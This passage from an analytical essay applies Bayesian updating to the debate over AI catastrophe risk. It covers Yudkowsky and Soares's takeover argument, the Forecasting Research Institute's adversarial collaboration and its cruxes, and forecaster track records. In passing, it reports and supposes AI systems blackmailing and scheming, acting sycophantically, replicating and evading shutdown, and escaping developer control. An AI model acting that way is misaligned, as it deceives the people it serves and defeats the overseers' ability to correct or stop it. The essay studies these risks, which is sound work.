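Vovk's *Convergence of opinions* (2023) proves a version of the original theorem in which either the two forecasts converge or at least one forecaster is discredited. Huttegger's *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics* (2015) extends the theorem to some cases where the evidence itself is uncertain. Those cases are closer to the AI debate, where people often disagree about what an incident report shows.

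None of these results bounds how long it takes for forecasts to merge, and for AI risk this is their main limitation. Suppose two people make the same forecasts for everything before 2060 and disagree only about the chance of a catastrophe that year, which one puts at 20% and the other at 2%. They satisfy the condition, but no evidence before 2060 can close the gap. Their forecasts will merge only when they see what happens, and if the catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to see it.

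In the example, twelve break-outs raise the evenly split observer's catastrophe probability from 14.0% to 17.0%. Further break-outs can make the observer more confident in the gradual misbehaviour story, but they can't raise the probability above 20%, the chance of catastrophe under that story, unless they also change that estimate.

### Predicting the outcome without the path

Some people think the outcome of AI development is easier to predict than the path to it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, reports in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book separates "hard calls" from "easy calls". Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when superintelligence (AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task) will arrive, whether it will need methods beyond today's language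 models, or what steps it would take to defeat humanity. They do claim to know the outcome, much as anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a cup of water without tracking its molecules.

Their favourite comparison is chess. A player weaker than the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to the book, addresses the worry that this is incoherent because a game's result follows from its moves. They reply that a person's beliefs about the result contain more than their best guesses about individual moves.

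This is correct, for a reason similar to the point about shared causes. If a weak player guessed Stockfish's moves one at a time, the resulting game would be at the player's own level, and Stockfish might well lose it. We can predict that Stockfish will win because its moves are connected by its aim of winning and its skill at choosing moves that achieve it.

*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains what is needed to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Yudkowsky's example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive, provided he knows that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city. A commenter on the essay adds that confidence in the chess champion Garry Kasparov, another of its examples, rests on his track record.

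For AI, the book's argument needs these premises, which mostly follow Adler's summary:

- Somebody builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. This is the "if" in the title. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a sceptical review, counts it as a step in the argument, but the book's central claim is conditional on it. Anyone who wants a catastrophe probability has to put a number on it.
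- The system ends up with goals that its developers didn't intend, because training nudges a system in rough directions and can't install exact aims.
- The system can achieve those goals best without thriving humans, who use up resources that it needs and might train a rival.
- The system is capable enough to get its way, whatever reasonable precautions people have taken.

The chess comparison supports only the premise about capability, and only in part. The supplement concludes that smarter AIs will more predictably reach whatever destination they are steering toward, but this does not show that the destination is fatal. We know Stockfish's goal exactly, and we know the goal of the friend in the car well enough, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a mature AI's preferences are practically impossible to predict. They still predict the outcome because they claim that nearly all the preferences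 it might have are bad for humans, and the chess comparison is not evidence for that claim.

Chess also has two players, fixed rules and an enormous record of past games. We have no record of conflicts between superintelligences and humanity, and it isn't obvious that such a conflict would have two sides.

The book's confidence therefore has to come from confidence in each premise. Someone who grants that superintelligence gets built, and gives each of the other three premises a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, arrives at 73%. At 0.7 each the result is 34%, and reaching 97% requires 0.99 each. Adler doesn't share the book's certainty, but his concern doesn't depend on it, because he considers even a 1–2% chance of everyone dying an outlandish risk to accept.

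### Evidence that can neither hurt nor help

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the website of the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that a theory with no testable predictions about systems before superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable". Under the conservation rule, if this year's news couldn't lower anyone's confidence in such a theory, it couldn't raise it either.

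Yudkowsky and Soares can appear to break this rule by counting AIs' bad behaviour as evidence and discounting their good behaviour. In their online material, they list six cases that they say are what one would expect if AIs have alien drives, and that contrast sharply with the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice. The cases include a Claude model that blackmailed and schemed, an update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic, and chatbots that drove users to delusion. Yet they also hold that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it to sound friendly.

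Treating misbehaviour as strong evidence and friendly behaviour as weak evidence can be consistent, if the weights are right. Suppose a test reveals serious misbehaviour with probability 0.10 under alien drives and 0.02 if niceness is easy (invented numbers). A bad result then multiplies the odds of alien drives over easy niceness by 5, while a clean result multiplies them by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. About nineteen independent clean tests therefore cancel one bad one, so it would be inconsistent to give friendly behaviour no weight at all.

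Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use these systems every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Those conversations run on a small number of models with similar training, so they count as far fewer than millions of independent observations. If they were all independent, multiplying 0.92 by itself millions of times would almost rule out the alien-drives theory. The six cases also count for fewer than six, because three of them involve Anthropic's models or a scenario that Anthropic constructed.

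Their better objection is that all six behaviours are recognisably human. People blackmail, flatter and hold antisemitic views. If the rival theory is that AIs pick up human drives from human text, these behaviours support it at least as much as they support the book's theory. They do count against the view that it's easy to make AIs nice, but that is not the only alternative to the book's theory.

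They also compare suspicion of friendly AIs with suspicion of a colleague who brings cookies to the office, since poisoners and generous people both share food. This comparison is weaker. We dismiss the poisoning theory because we already know a great deal about colleagues, and the cookies add little evidence. But the two sides dispute what we should believe about an AI's motives before seeing it behave well.

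Defenders of the outcome claim have a decent answer to the charge that it is unfalsifiable. A test always compares a view with a rival view. If the rival also expects the next few years to be uneventful, uneventful years favor neither view, and "superintelligence will be fine" is as untested as "superintelligence will kill everyone". Past evidence did count against people who thought powerful AI was impossible or very far away. Against a rival who expects powerful AI and a good outcome, support for the claim has to come from the arguments for its premises.

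The defenders can add that an outcome is sometimes easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can say exactly when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. Evidence can still count against that forecast. If the atom is still there after ten minutes, the stated half-life is probably wrong. An astronomer who predicts an asteroid impact can likewise say where the asteroid should appear in the sky next month. The book gives no date for superintelligence, so uneventful years are almost no evidence against its claim.

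Yudkowsky and Soares expect little from earlier systems because engineers can test ideas and fix mistakes only until an AI is strong enough to kill everyone. After that, the ideas have to work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp line. They expect AIs to pass through a long middle range in which, like Microsoft, they can't easily be shut down but also can't take over the world. They also credit repeated deployment and patching for making models far more responsive to instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

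If there is a long middle range in which AIs can partly resist control, those AIs will show whether patching still works, and a record of incidents can slowly help distinguish between the camps' views. If AIs instead go abruptly from being unable to resist control to being able to, the most informative observation will come too late to use. In the meantime, people can observe how gradually AI systems gain this ability, so near-term evidence bears on whether the transition is gradual or abrupt, even where it can't yet bear on the final outcome.

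## How much near-term evidence could bring the camps together

If AI systems gain the ability to resist control gradually, people will have evidence to argue about before they learn the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked some opponents how they would react to such evidence. The 20% and 0.12% medians quoted earlier come from its adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work out together what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the participants spent April and May 2023 looking for cruxes, mostly questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

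### Who took part and how far they moved

The sceptical group had two subject experts and nine superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. In an earlier tournament, all eleven had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended some of them.

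The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent, in which both had to summarise the other's view and then propose cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and asked for about an hour's work on each of four questions.

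Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they had become more hopeful about policy because governments and the public were reacting to the recent release of GPT-4, so part of this small convergence came from the news rather than the discussion.

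Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the remaining gap. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other side's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched the arguments that side gave. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to avoid extinction. The sceptics' own first argument was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct. The two groups may have disagreed about whether survival or extinction needs the longer explanation.

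Small shifts in belief seem common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

### How much an answer would move one person

The *value of information* of a question measures how much a person expects its answer to change their estimate of catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues give the case of someone who puts catastrophe at 20%, and who thinks it 35% likely that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, this person will go to 28%. If it doesn't, they will go to 15.7%. (The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 20%, as the conservation rule requires.)

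The reported value for this question, 0.0045, is the mutual information between the answer and the catastrophe in base-10 logarithms, which equals 0.015 bits. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would give the same person 0.72 bits, so the question supplies about 2% of the information they could get. This percentage makes it easier to compare the groups, because someone at 0.1% is already nearly certain the catastrophe won't happen, and no question can give them much information in absolute terms.

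The logarithms matter because the sceptics' estimates are so low. A move from 0.1% to 0.2% is only a tenth of a percentage point, but it doubles the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think such a move is often more meaningful than one from 15% to 18%.

### How much an answer would close a gap

The *value of discrimination* of a question for two people is their current disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect after learning the answer. A question with a positive value is a convergent crux, and one with a negative value is a divergent crux. Disagreement here means relative entropy taken in both directions, or what each person would gain in forecasting score by switching to the other's estimate if the other is right.

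Rosenberg and colleagues work this out for two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael. The question is whether METR (formerly ARC Evals, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
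|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Estimate if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A yes to the question would widen the gap between Blake and Yael, and a no would narrow it. To average the two outcomes, Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds of a yes, which gives a probability of 22.2%. They report that the question should remove 5.35% of the disagreement, shrinking the gap by 1.2 points, from 22.7 to 21.48. Averaging the two gaps directly gives 21.7, a fall of 1.0 point. The results seem to differ because they applied the 5.35%, which is a share of relative entropy, to the gap in points. Either way the effect is small, even though this was one of the best questions anybody found.

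The expected gap after the answer also depends on whose probability of a yes we use. It is still 22.7 points with Yael's 31.5%, but 20.9 with Blake's 15%. Yael's estimate already accounts for a fair chance of bad news, so Yael expects the answer to leave it unchanged on average. Blake thinks bad news is less likely, and so expects the answer to lower Yael's estimate on average.

No two people who agree on how likely an event is can expect it to bring their estimates closer on average. By the conservation rule, the average gap stays the same, or grows if some answer would reverse which of them has the higher estimate. The same is true of relative entropy, because their disagreement averaged over the possible answers is never smaller than the disagreement between their average estimates. A convergent crux needs an event whose probability the two people dispute but whose implications they more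 or less agree on.

In an illustration by Rosenberg and colleagues, one person puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused transformative economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, which the first person puts at 1% and the second at 44%. Learning whether it happens would remove over 99% of their disagreement.

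In their joint statement in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor agree about benchmarks. This is useful because it stops either side from claiming a saturated benchmark as support for its view, but for the same reason a saturated benchmark can't be expected to bring them together. Whether strong AGI arrives and spreads within a decade is a much better test, because the *AI 2027* team considers that outcome far more likely than Narayanan and Kapoor do, though it may take the whole decade to get the answer.

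### Different questions for different groups

The table shows some of the questions with the highest value for at least one group. Each figure is a median, expressed as a percentage of the largest possible value. The last column covers all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

| Event by 2030 | Information, concerned group | Information, sceptical group | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
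| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their catastrophe estimates | 2.43% | 0% | −10.33% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other | 2.04% | 0% | 2.11% |
| Experts agree on an in-principle solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% | −1.95% |
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
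| Superforecasters expect a technology that could cause extinction to exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% | 0% |

Apart from the METR question, evidence that would change one group's risk estimates would barely change the other's. An agreed solution to alignment would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2%. The median participant in each group gives such a solution a 5% chance, but it wouldn't change the median sceptic's estimate at all. Many sceptics thought that killing everybody is very hard, so they would learn more from progress in lethal technology.

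Each group's best question is whether people like themselves will have changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the answer would matter mostly as information, not as a reason to defer, because a trusted person who has become much less worried has probably learned something. That is reasonable, but the question doesn't identify what that person learned, so participants would still have to find the crux by working out what changed their peers' minds.

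Several popular topics scored zero for the median member of both groups, including US economic growth of 4% a year, mandatory testing of AI systems before release, and AI that writes review articles and hit apps by itself. A question about *instrumental convergence* also scored zero. This is the idea that agents with very different goals will adopt the same sub-goals, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. The question was whether there would be four peer-reviewed examples of this in AI models. It scored zero even though the median probability was 65% in the concerned group and 14% in the sceptical group. One concerned participant said such examples were not very difficult to produce, and a sceptic said he had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have one. Both groups thought the idea was important, so a better question about it might have done well.

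Even participants' own best questions were much less informative than knowing the outcome would be. The median concerned participant's best question was 5.3% as informative as knowing the outcome, and the median sceptic's was 9.5% as informative.

### How well this fits the within-camp pattern

One group can learn a lot from a question without the gap between groups closing, much as an event can shift weight within a camp while barely changing the odds between camps. The clearest example is whether three of the five alignment researchers will halve their estimates. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, would drop to 15% on a yes and rise to about 34% on a no. Claire, a sceptic at 0.0000001%, would stay there either way. Riley thinks a yes is 20% likely and Claire 1%, so the probable result is a no, which would move Riley further from Claire. By Riley's own probabilities, the expected gap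 doesn't change.

Riley is uncertain here about things that Claire doesn't think are relevant, such as whether alignment researchers can make progress on the problem. In a mixture model, Riley's sub-scenarios give the event different probabilities, while Claire's either give it the same probability or differ in ways that have no bearing on extinction.

The comparison is also loose because the value of information counts only changes in the estimate of catastrophe, so it can miss very large shifts of weight. The invented break-out carried about 0.31 bits of expected information about which sub-scenario was true. For the evenly split observer, it carried only 0.0001 bits about whether a catastrophe will happen, because the shifts nearly cancelled. Rosenberg and colleagues would have given such an event a score of about zero. A zero in the table therefore shows only that people would end up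 about as worried as before, even if their picture of the future changed.

The concerned group's 25% chance of a yes on the METR question and the sceptics' 1% are forecasts by groups of people, not likelihoods under each camp's model, so their ratio of 25 isn't a Bayes factor between the camps.

Some of the best evidence for sub-scenarios comes from disagreements within a group. If the METR question resolved yes, some concerned participants would be more worried, because dangerous AI would be closer than they thought, while others would be less worried, because testers would have caught the problem in time. Six of the eleven would be reassured if world economic growth exceeded 15% in some year before 2070, and five would be alarmed. Some argued that such growth would show that people can control very powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign of dangerous AI to come. The growth question was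 the most informative of all for the concerned group, at 8.9% of the maximum, and was expected to increase their disagreement with the sceptics.

### The question about replication and shutdown

The METR question was the most convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting its quick and slow versions together. The next most common, whether an AI will write and release better AI-writing software without being asked, was the most convergent crux for seven pairs.

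The expected convergence comes mostly from a no. If the answer is no, the concerned median falls from 25% to 22.8%, since several years will have passed without abilities that many in the group expected. If it is yes, the concerned median is 25% and the sceptical median rises from 0.1% to 1%. (One person couldn't give that set of concerned numbers, because a no would have to be balanced by a rise after a yes. Each figure is a median over different people.)

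A yes would narrow the gap between the medians only from 24.9 to 24 percentage points, but it would remove about 40% of the disagreement as measured by relative entropy, because the sceptics would have multiplied their estimate by ten. This large update is consistent with the sceptics' statement that theoretical arguments hadn't persuaded them but a demonstration might. The sceptics gave a yes a 1% chance, so it adds little to the average.

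The question can't resolve no until 31 December 2030, though it can resolve yes sooner. The concerned participants therefore have to wait for most of the reassurance, though each uneventful year should provide a little. A yes also requires a published judgement that leading models have all three abilities and can evade deactivation "in the wild", so a single escape from a test environment wouldn't be enough.

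It is less clear whether such a judgement would settle anything. James, a sceptic, pointed out that the three abilities might exist "only barely", that a model might have them and never use them, that the question doesn't require harm to anyone, and that a yes would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought that, for models that run on specialised hardware, one of the detailed criteria was far harder than the others and would take a team of human engineers to meet. If that is right, AI systems could become alarming in most of the ways the participants had in mind while the official answer remained no. A no should then reassure the concerned group less than its forecasts imply.

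### Where the disagreement lies

Evidence by 2030 does little to bring the groups together, partly because they largely agree that powerful AI will exist. The median sceptic gives a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks, and the median concerned participant gives 88%. These sceptics put very little weight on AI progress stalling. They put 20% on people developing powerful AI but not deploying it widely, whether because of the cost or by agreement, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

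Asked when AI will displace humans as the main force that shapes the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, which adds the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being to extinction. The medians were:

| Period in which a bad outcome from AI first happens | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
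|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these | 60% | 70% |

The two groups' risk forecasts over a thousand years are fairly close, and many of the sceptics regarded their own numbers as worryingly high. The groups still disagree, because the sceptics spread the risk over a millennium, which leaves time for the engineering and politics they count on, while the other group concentrates it in the next few decades. Forecasts for the year 3023 also deserve hardly any trust, as several participants said. But the table shows why evidence from the 2020s is a poor test. A sceptic who expects trouble mainly after 2200 predicts much the same 2030 as someone who expects none.

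### Do accurate forecasters agree about the long run?

Another approach is to check whose forecasts have been right so far. The sceptics came from an earlier tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts with what happened.

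On AI, both groups had expected too little, and the superforecasters did worse. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, an overview of the results, these were the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
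| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the two groups are treated as rival forecasters of AI progress, the experts beat the superforecasters by a factor of between 2 and 4 on each of the four results. Multiplying these factors gives about 65, but that counts the same surprise four times, because all four results reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress. The true combined factor is probably much closer to the factor for a single result than to 65.

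On other subjects, by contrast, superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the experts more so. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two crude rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlation between a person's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk was close to zero for every risk, and never statistically significant. Track records therefore did little to settle the disagreement. The result is weaker evidence about AI in particular, because the 38 questions also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology, and skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with skill at forecasting AI.

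The result also weakens an argument about the adversarial collaboration. Another commenter on the forum summary wrote that if a long, complicated argument fails to move clever people chosen for their forecasting record, this is an extremely strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. The sceptics' reluctance is some evidence, since they spent more time on the project than their opponents and had less at stake. But "extremely strong" overstates it, because superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions with horizons of up to about two years, and they have since done worse than the experts on AI. The concerned side can't conclude that the argument is good either, because faster progress on benchmarks is little evidence of whether a capable system would want to harm anyone.

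### How far to trust the numbers

The collaboration had 22 participants, whom the organisers had picked because they disagreed. Few had estimates between 1% and 10%, so the 22.7-point gap is the difference between two selected groups and doesn't show the spread of informed opinion. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that, with so few participants, chance could have produced much of the ranking of the questions.

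The conditional forecasts are also unstable. Participants answered the METR question twice with slightly different wording, once in about ten minutes and once in about an hour. The concerned group's median chance of a yes was 40% in the quick version and 25% in the slow one, and the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe after a yes was 0.25% and 1% respectively. For a question about two AI incidents with rising death tolls, even the direction of the update changed. The event would have moved the concerned median to 37% in the quick version, well above its starting point, and to 17% in the slow one, well below. Some of this may come from differences in wording or in who answered, but a person who can't say whether an event would raise or lower their estimate doesn't yet have a crux. The METR question ranked near the top in both versions for closing the gap, which is reassuring.

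Participants stated what they would believe if a question resolved yes, and the organisers calculated what a no would imply. As Carlsmith's point about gut reactions suggests, people who imagine an AI evading shutdown in a ten-minute exercise may react quite differently to a real one. Participants may also imagine different events when they read "AI resists shutdown". A sceptic probably pictures a technicality that satisfies the criteria, while a concerned participant pictures a system that defies a government.

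Most participants seem to have taken the questions to be about everything a yes would imply, not only the effects of the event itself. If they would be more worried after the United States regulated AI strictly, for example, it could be because something frightening had prompted the law. That reading suits a study of evidence, but it means the numbers don't show which policies would reduce the risk.

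The effects of the cruxes can't be added up, because the organisers never asked what people would believe if several events happened together. If METR finds self-replicating AI, AI is also more likely to write and release its own software, so the second finding would shift beliefs less than it would alone. Findings could also have more effect together, since three alarming ones in a row might persuade a sceptic who could explain away each of them separately.

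The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would reduce the disagreement much, since otherwise they would already disagree less. This is plausible for people who have argued for eight weeks, but it doesn't always hold. In the illustration where one question closes 99% of the gap, the disagreement is large, and it arises simply because two people dispute whether a single event will happen. The participants didn't find a pre-2030 event like that, but somebody else might.

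Surveying the same people repeatedly would avoid relying on imagined reactions. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched a panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, who are to be asked for forecasts roughly every month. If researchers ask the members of such a panel what they expect and why, both before and after an event, they can measure the update directly.

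## Sub-scenarios added or reweighted after the event

A panel that records its forecasts before an event has at least a rough record of what its members believed. Most people in the AI debate have no such record, so when an event surprises them, they can adjust their camp's mixture afterwards, often without noticing. Bayes' rule requires some of these adjustments, but others give a camp credit for a prediction it never made.

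### The accounting rule

In the invented runaway, an AI system stays outside its developers' control for months. The event has a likelihood of 0.41 under the concerned camp and 0.03 under the sceptical camp, a Bayes factor of nearly 14 against the sceptics. A sceptic then responds with a new story in which AI systems do escape their developers, but sit on rented servers doing little, and society gets used to them as it did to computer viruses. We can generously give the runaway a likelihood of 1 under this story.

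How much the story helps the sceptical camp depends on the story's weight before the runaway. Nobody had thought of it, so it had no weight of its own, but a careful sceptic would have reserved some weight for "none of the above". A story invented after an event can have at most the weight its camp had reserved beforehand. With a reserve of 10%, a new story adds at most 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to the camp's likelihood, even if it fits the event perfectly.

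The table applies the rule to the runaway. A 10% reserve reduces the contribution of the three original stories from 0.03 to 0.027.

| Weight of the new story | Sceptical camp's likelihood | Bayes factor for the concerned camp |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no reserve | 0.030 | 13.7 |
| 0.01 (a tenth of the reserve) | 0.037 | 11.1 |
| 0.1 (the whole reserve) | 0.127 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 (chosen after the runaway) | 0.515 | 0.8 |

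In the last row, the sceptic finds the new story so convincing that they treat it as if it had always held half the camp's weight. This turns strong evidence against the sceptical camp into slight evidence for it. The third row gives the new story the most weight the rule allows, which is probably too much, because the reserve also has to cover the unimagined stories in which no runaway happens.

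Sceptics may well be right to find the new story convincing. If it drew on the whole reserve, it now has 0.1/0.127 = 79% of the sceptical camp's weight. A sceptic can therefore reasonably think that if their camp is right, it is probably because the story they came up with last week is true. But the sceptical camp still loses weight because it gave the event a lower probability than the concerned camp did, and even odds move to 76 to 24 in favour of the concerned camp.

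People can also change a mixture after the event by reweighting its existing sub-scenarios. The break-out correctly raised ordinary engineering from 50% to 92% of the sceptical camp's weight. But if a sceptic then uses the new weights to score the same break-out, the camp's likelihood becomes 0.65 instead of 0.38, and the Bayes factor for the concerned camp falls from 1.42 to 0.83. The new weights already take this break-out into account, so they should only be used to score the next one.

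Another way around the rule is to claim that the new story was already part of an old one. Under the ordinary engineering story, the runaway had a probability of 0.05. A version of that story in which the runaway was certain can have had at most 5% of the story's weight, because a larger share would have put the average above 0.05. Anyone who claims a larger share is saying that the 0.05 was wrong, and ought to be able to point to something they wrote earlier that supports this.

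A camp that uses its reserve to explain one surprising event takes a fairly small penalty in likelihood, but the penalties multiply. Suppose three events in a row each have almost no chance under a camp's named stories, and each time the camp adds a new story and reserves another 10% of its probability for unnamed ones. Its likelihood for the three events is at most about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. A rival that gave each event an even chance has a likelihood of 0.125, which is 125 times as high.

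### Inventing a story late is allowed

The rule limits how much credit a new story gets, but people can still think of new ones. *Bayesian learning* (De Heide, 2021) discusses "open-minded Bayesianism", a logic that lets people add statistical hypotheses while still learning from the data. Wenmackers and Romeijn developed it from older ideas of the philosophers Abner Shimony and Hilary Putnam.

A theory that is proposed late and given a small weight can still become the most probable one if all the others make the evidence improbable enough. General relativity therefore fits the rule, even though Einstein produced it decades after astronomers had noticed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Newton's theory made the anomaly improbable once searches near the Sun had found no extra planet. A new story about AI, unlike Einstein's theory, usually has many details that its inventor can choose knowing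 what happened.

A footnote to *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* accepts that theories which only explain the past can suffer from hindsight bias. It suggests that this often isn't an issue for AI, because people don't agree on what has happened so far, and that a concise account of the past which all sides accepted would be real progress. Such an account would be progress, but the disagreement seems to make hindsight bias more of a problem, because it is easier to fit a theory to a past that people describe in different ways.

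### When an assumption should take the blame

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, pointed out that a physicist never tests one hypothesis alone. Every prediction also depends on other assumptions, such as those about the instruments, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended this to all beliefs. Imre Lakatos described how scientists protect a "hard core" of central claims by changing a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions when predictions fail. He thought this was fine as long as the changes kept leading to new predictions, some of which came true.

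The AI debate has the same structure. Someone concerned about AI might hold the core claim that catastrophe is fairly likely and the auxiliary assumption that AI capabilities will jump suddenly. If progress turns out to be gradual, they can give up that assumption and still hold the core claim.

Bayes' rule divides the blame according to how probable each part was. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, gives a formula due to the philosopher Michael Strevens. Let h be the probability of the core claim before the event, and a the probability of the auxiliary assumption given that the core claim is true. The formula covers an event that refutes the combination of the two and was certain to happen otherwise:

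new probability of the core claim = h × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − a × h)

| Core claim before (h) | Assumption, given the core claim (a) | Core claim after |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 50% | 90% | 9% |

In the first row, the event counts mostly against the assumption. If the assumption was equally likely whether or not the core claim is true, its probability falls from 50% to 9%. In the second row, someone who had been almost sure of both the core claim and the assumption has to become unsure of both.

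Strevens's formula is the between-camp update in different notation. The sub-scenarios that survive the event hold 1 − a of the camp's weight, so the camp's likelihood is 1 − a and its rival's is 1. A core claim can survive the loss of an assumption to the extent that its supporters had already allowed for other ways it could be true. In *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001), Strevens argues that the older Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think the blame for a failed prediction can't be divided, and offers his own as a replacement.

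The formula assumes that the surviving stories made the event certain. If they made it only 50% likely, the 82% in the first row drops to 69%. Gershman defends the assumption as a description of how people think, since they tend to favour a few explanations that each make the evidence nearly certain. He uses this to show that a belief can withstand contrary evidence without wishful thinking. But the conservation rule still applies. Stories that guaranteed gradual progress ruled out a sudden jump, so the formula doesn't apply to a camp that would have explained either outcome equally well.

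Gershman also treats "ad hoc" explanations as hypotheses with a low prior probability and a high likelihood, not as a special kind of mistake. Some of them are true. The astronomer Le Verrier helped to find Neptune, but he was wrong about Vulcan, the planet he proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, and he believed in it until he died.

### Should whole positions have probabilities?

Gelman and Shalizi (2011) argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that every model used in social science is false, and that with enough data an analyst could reject any of them. Dividing probability among a list of models, as the updates above do, assumes that one of them is exactly right, so it can't reveal a fault they all share. Gelman and Shalizi recommend checking a model against the data and expanding it where it fails.

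Their own work on American voting is an example of the method. They began with a model in which higher income shifted voters toward the Republicans by the same amount in every state. The model didn't match the survey data, so they let the effect of income vary by state. They then found that the voting gap between rich and poor people was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

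AI sub-scenarios are surely false in detail too, and on this view adding one after a surprise is good practice. This is compatible with the accounting rule, because the new sub-scenario should improve the camp's next forecast but can't improve the one it has already made.

The objection matters more for the odds between camps. Suppose an event had a probability of 0.02 under one camp's named stories and 0.001 under the other's. The Bayes factor of 20 strongly favors the first camp, although both lists predicted the event poorly. If each camp instead reserves 10% of its probability for unlisted stories, and we guess that the event has a likelihood of 0.3 under those, the camp likelihoods become 0.048 and 0.031 and the factor falls to about 1.6. An event that surprises both camps is mainly evidence that their lists were incomplete, and neither camp should claim much support from it.

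A camp's general view, such as "an AI catastrophe is fairly likely", can still be right even if every published scenario of how it would happen is wrong.

### How the arguments for concern changed

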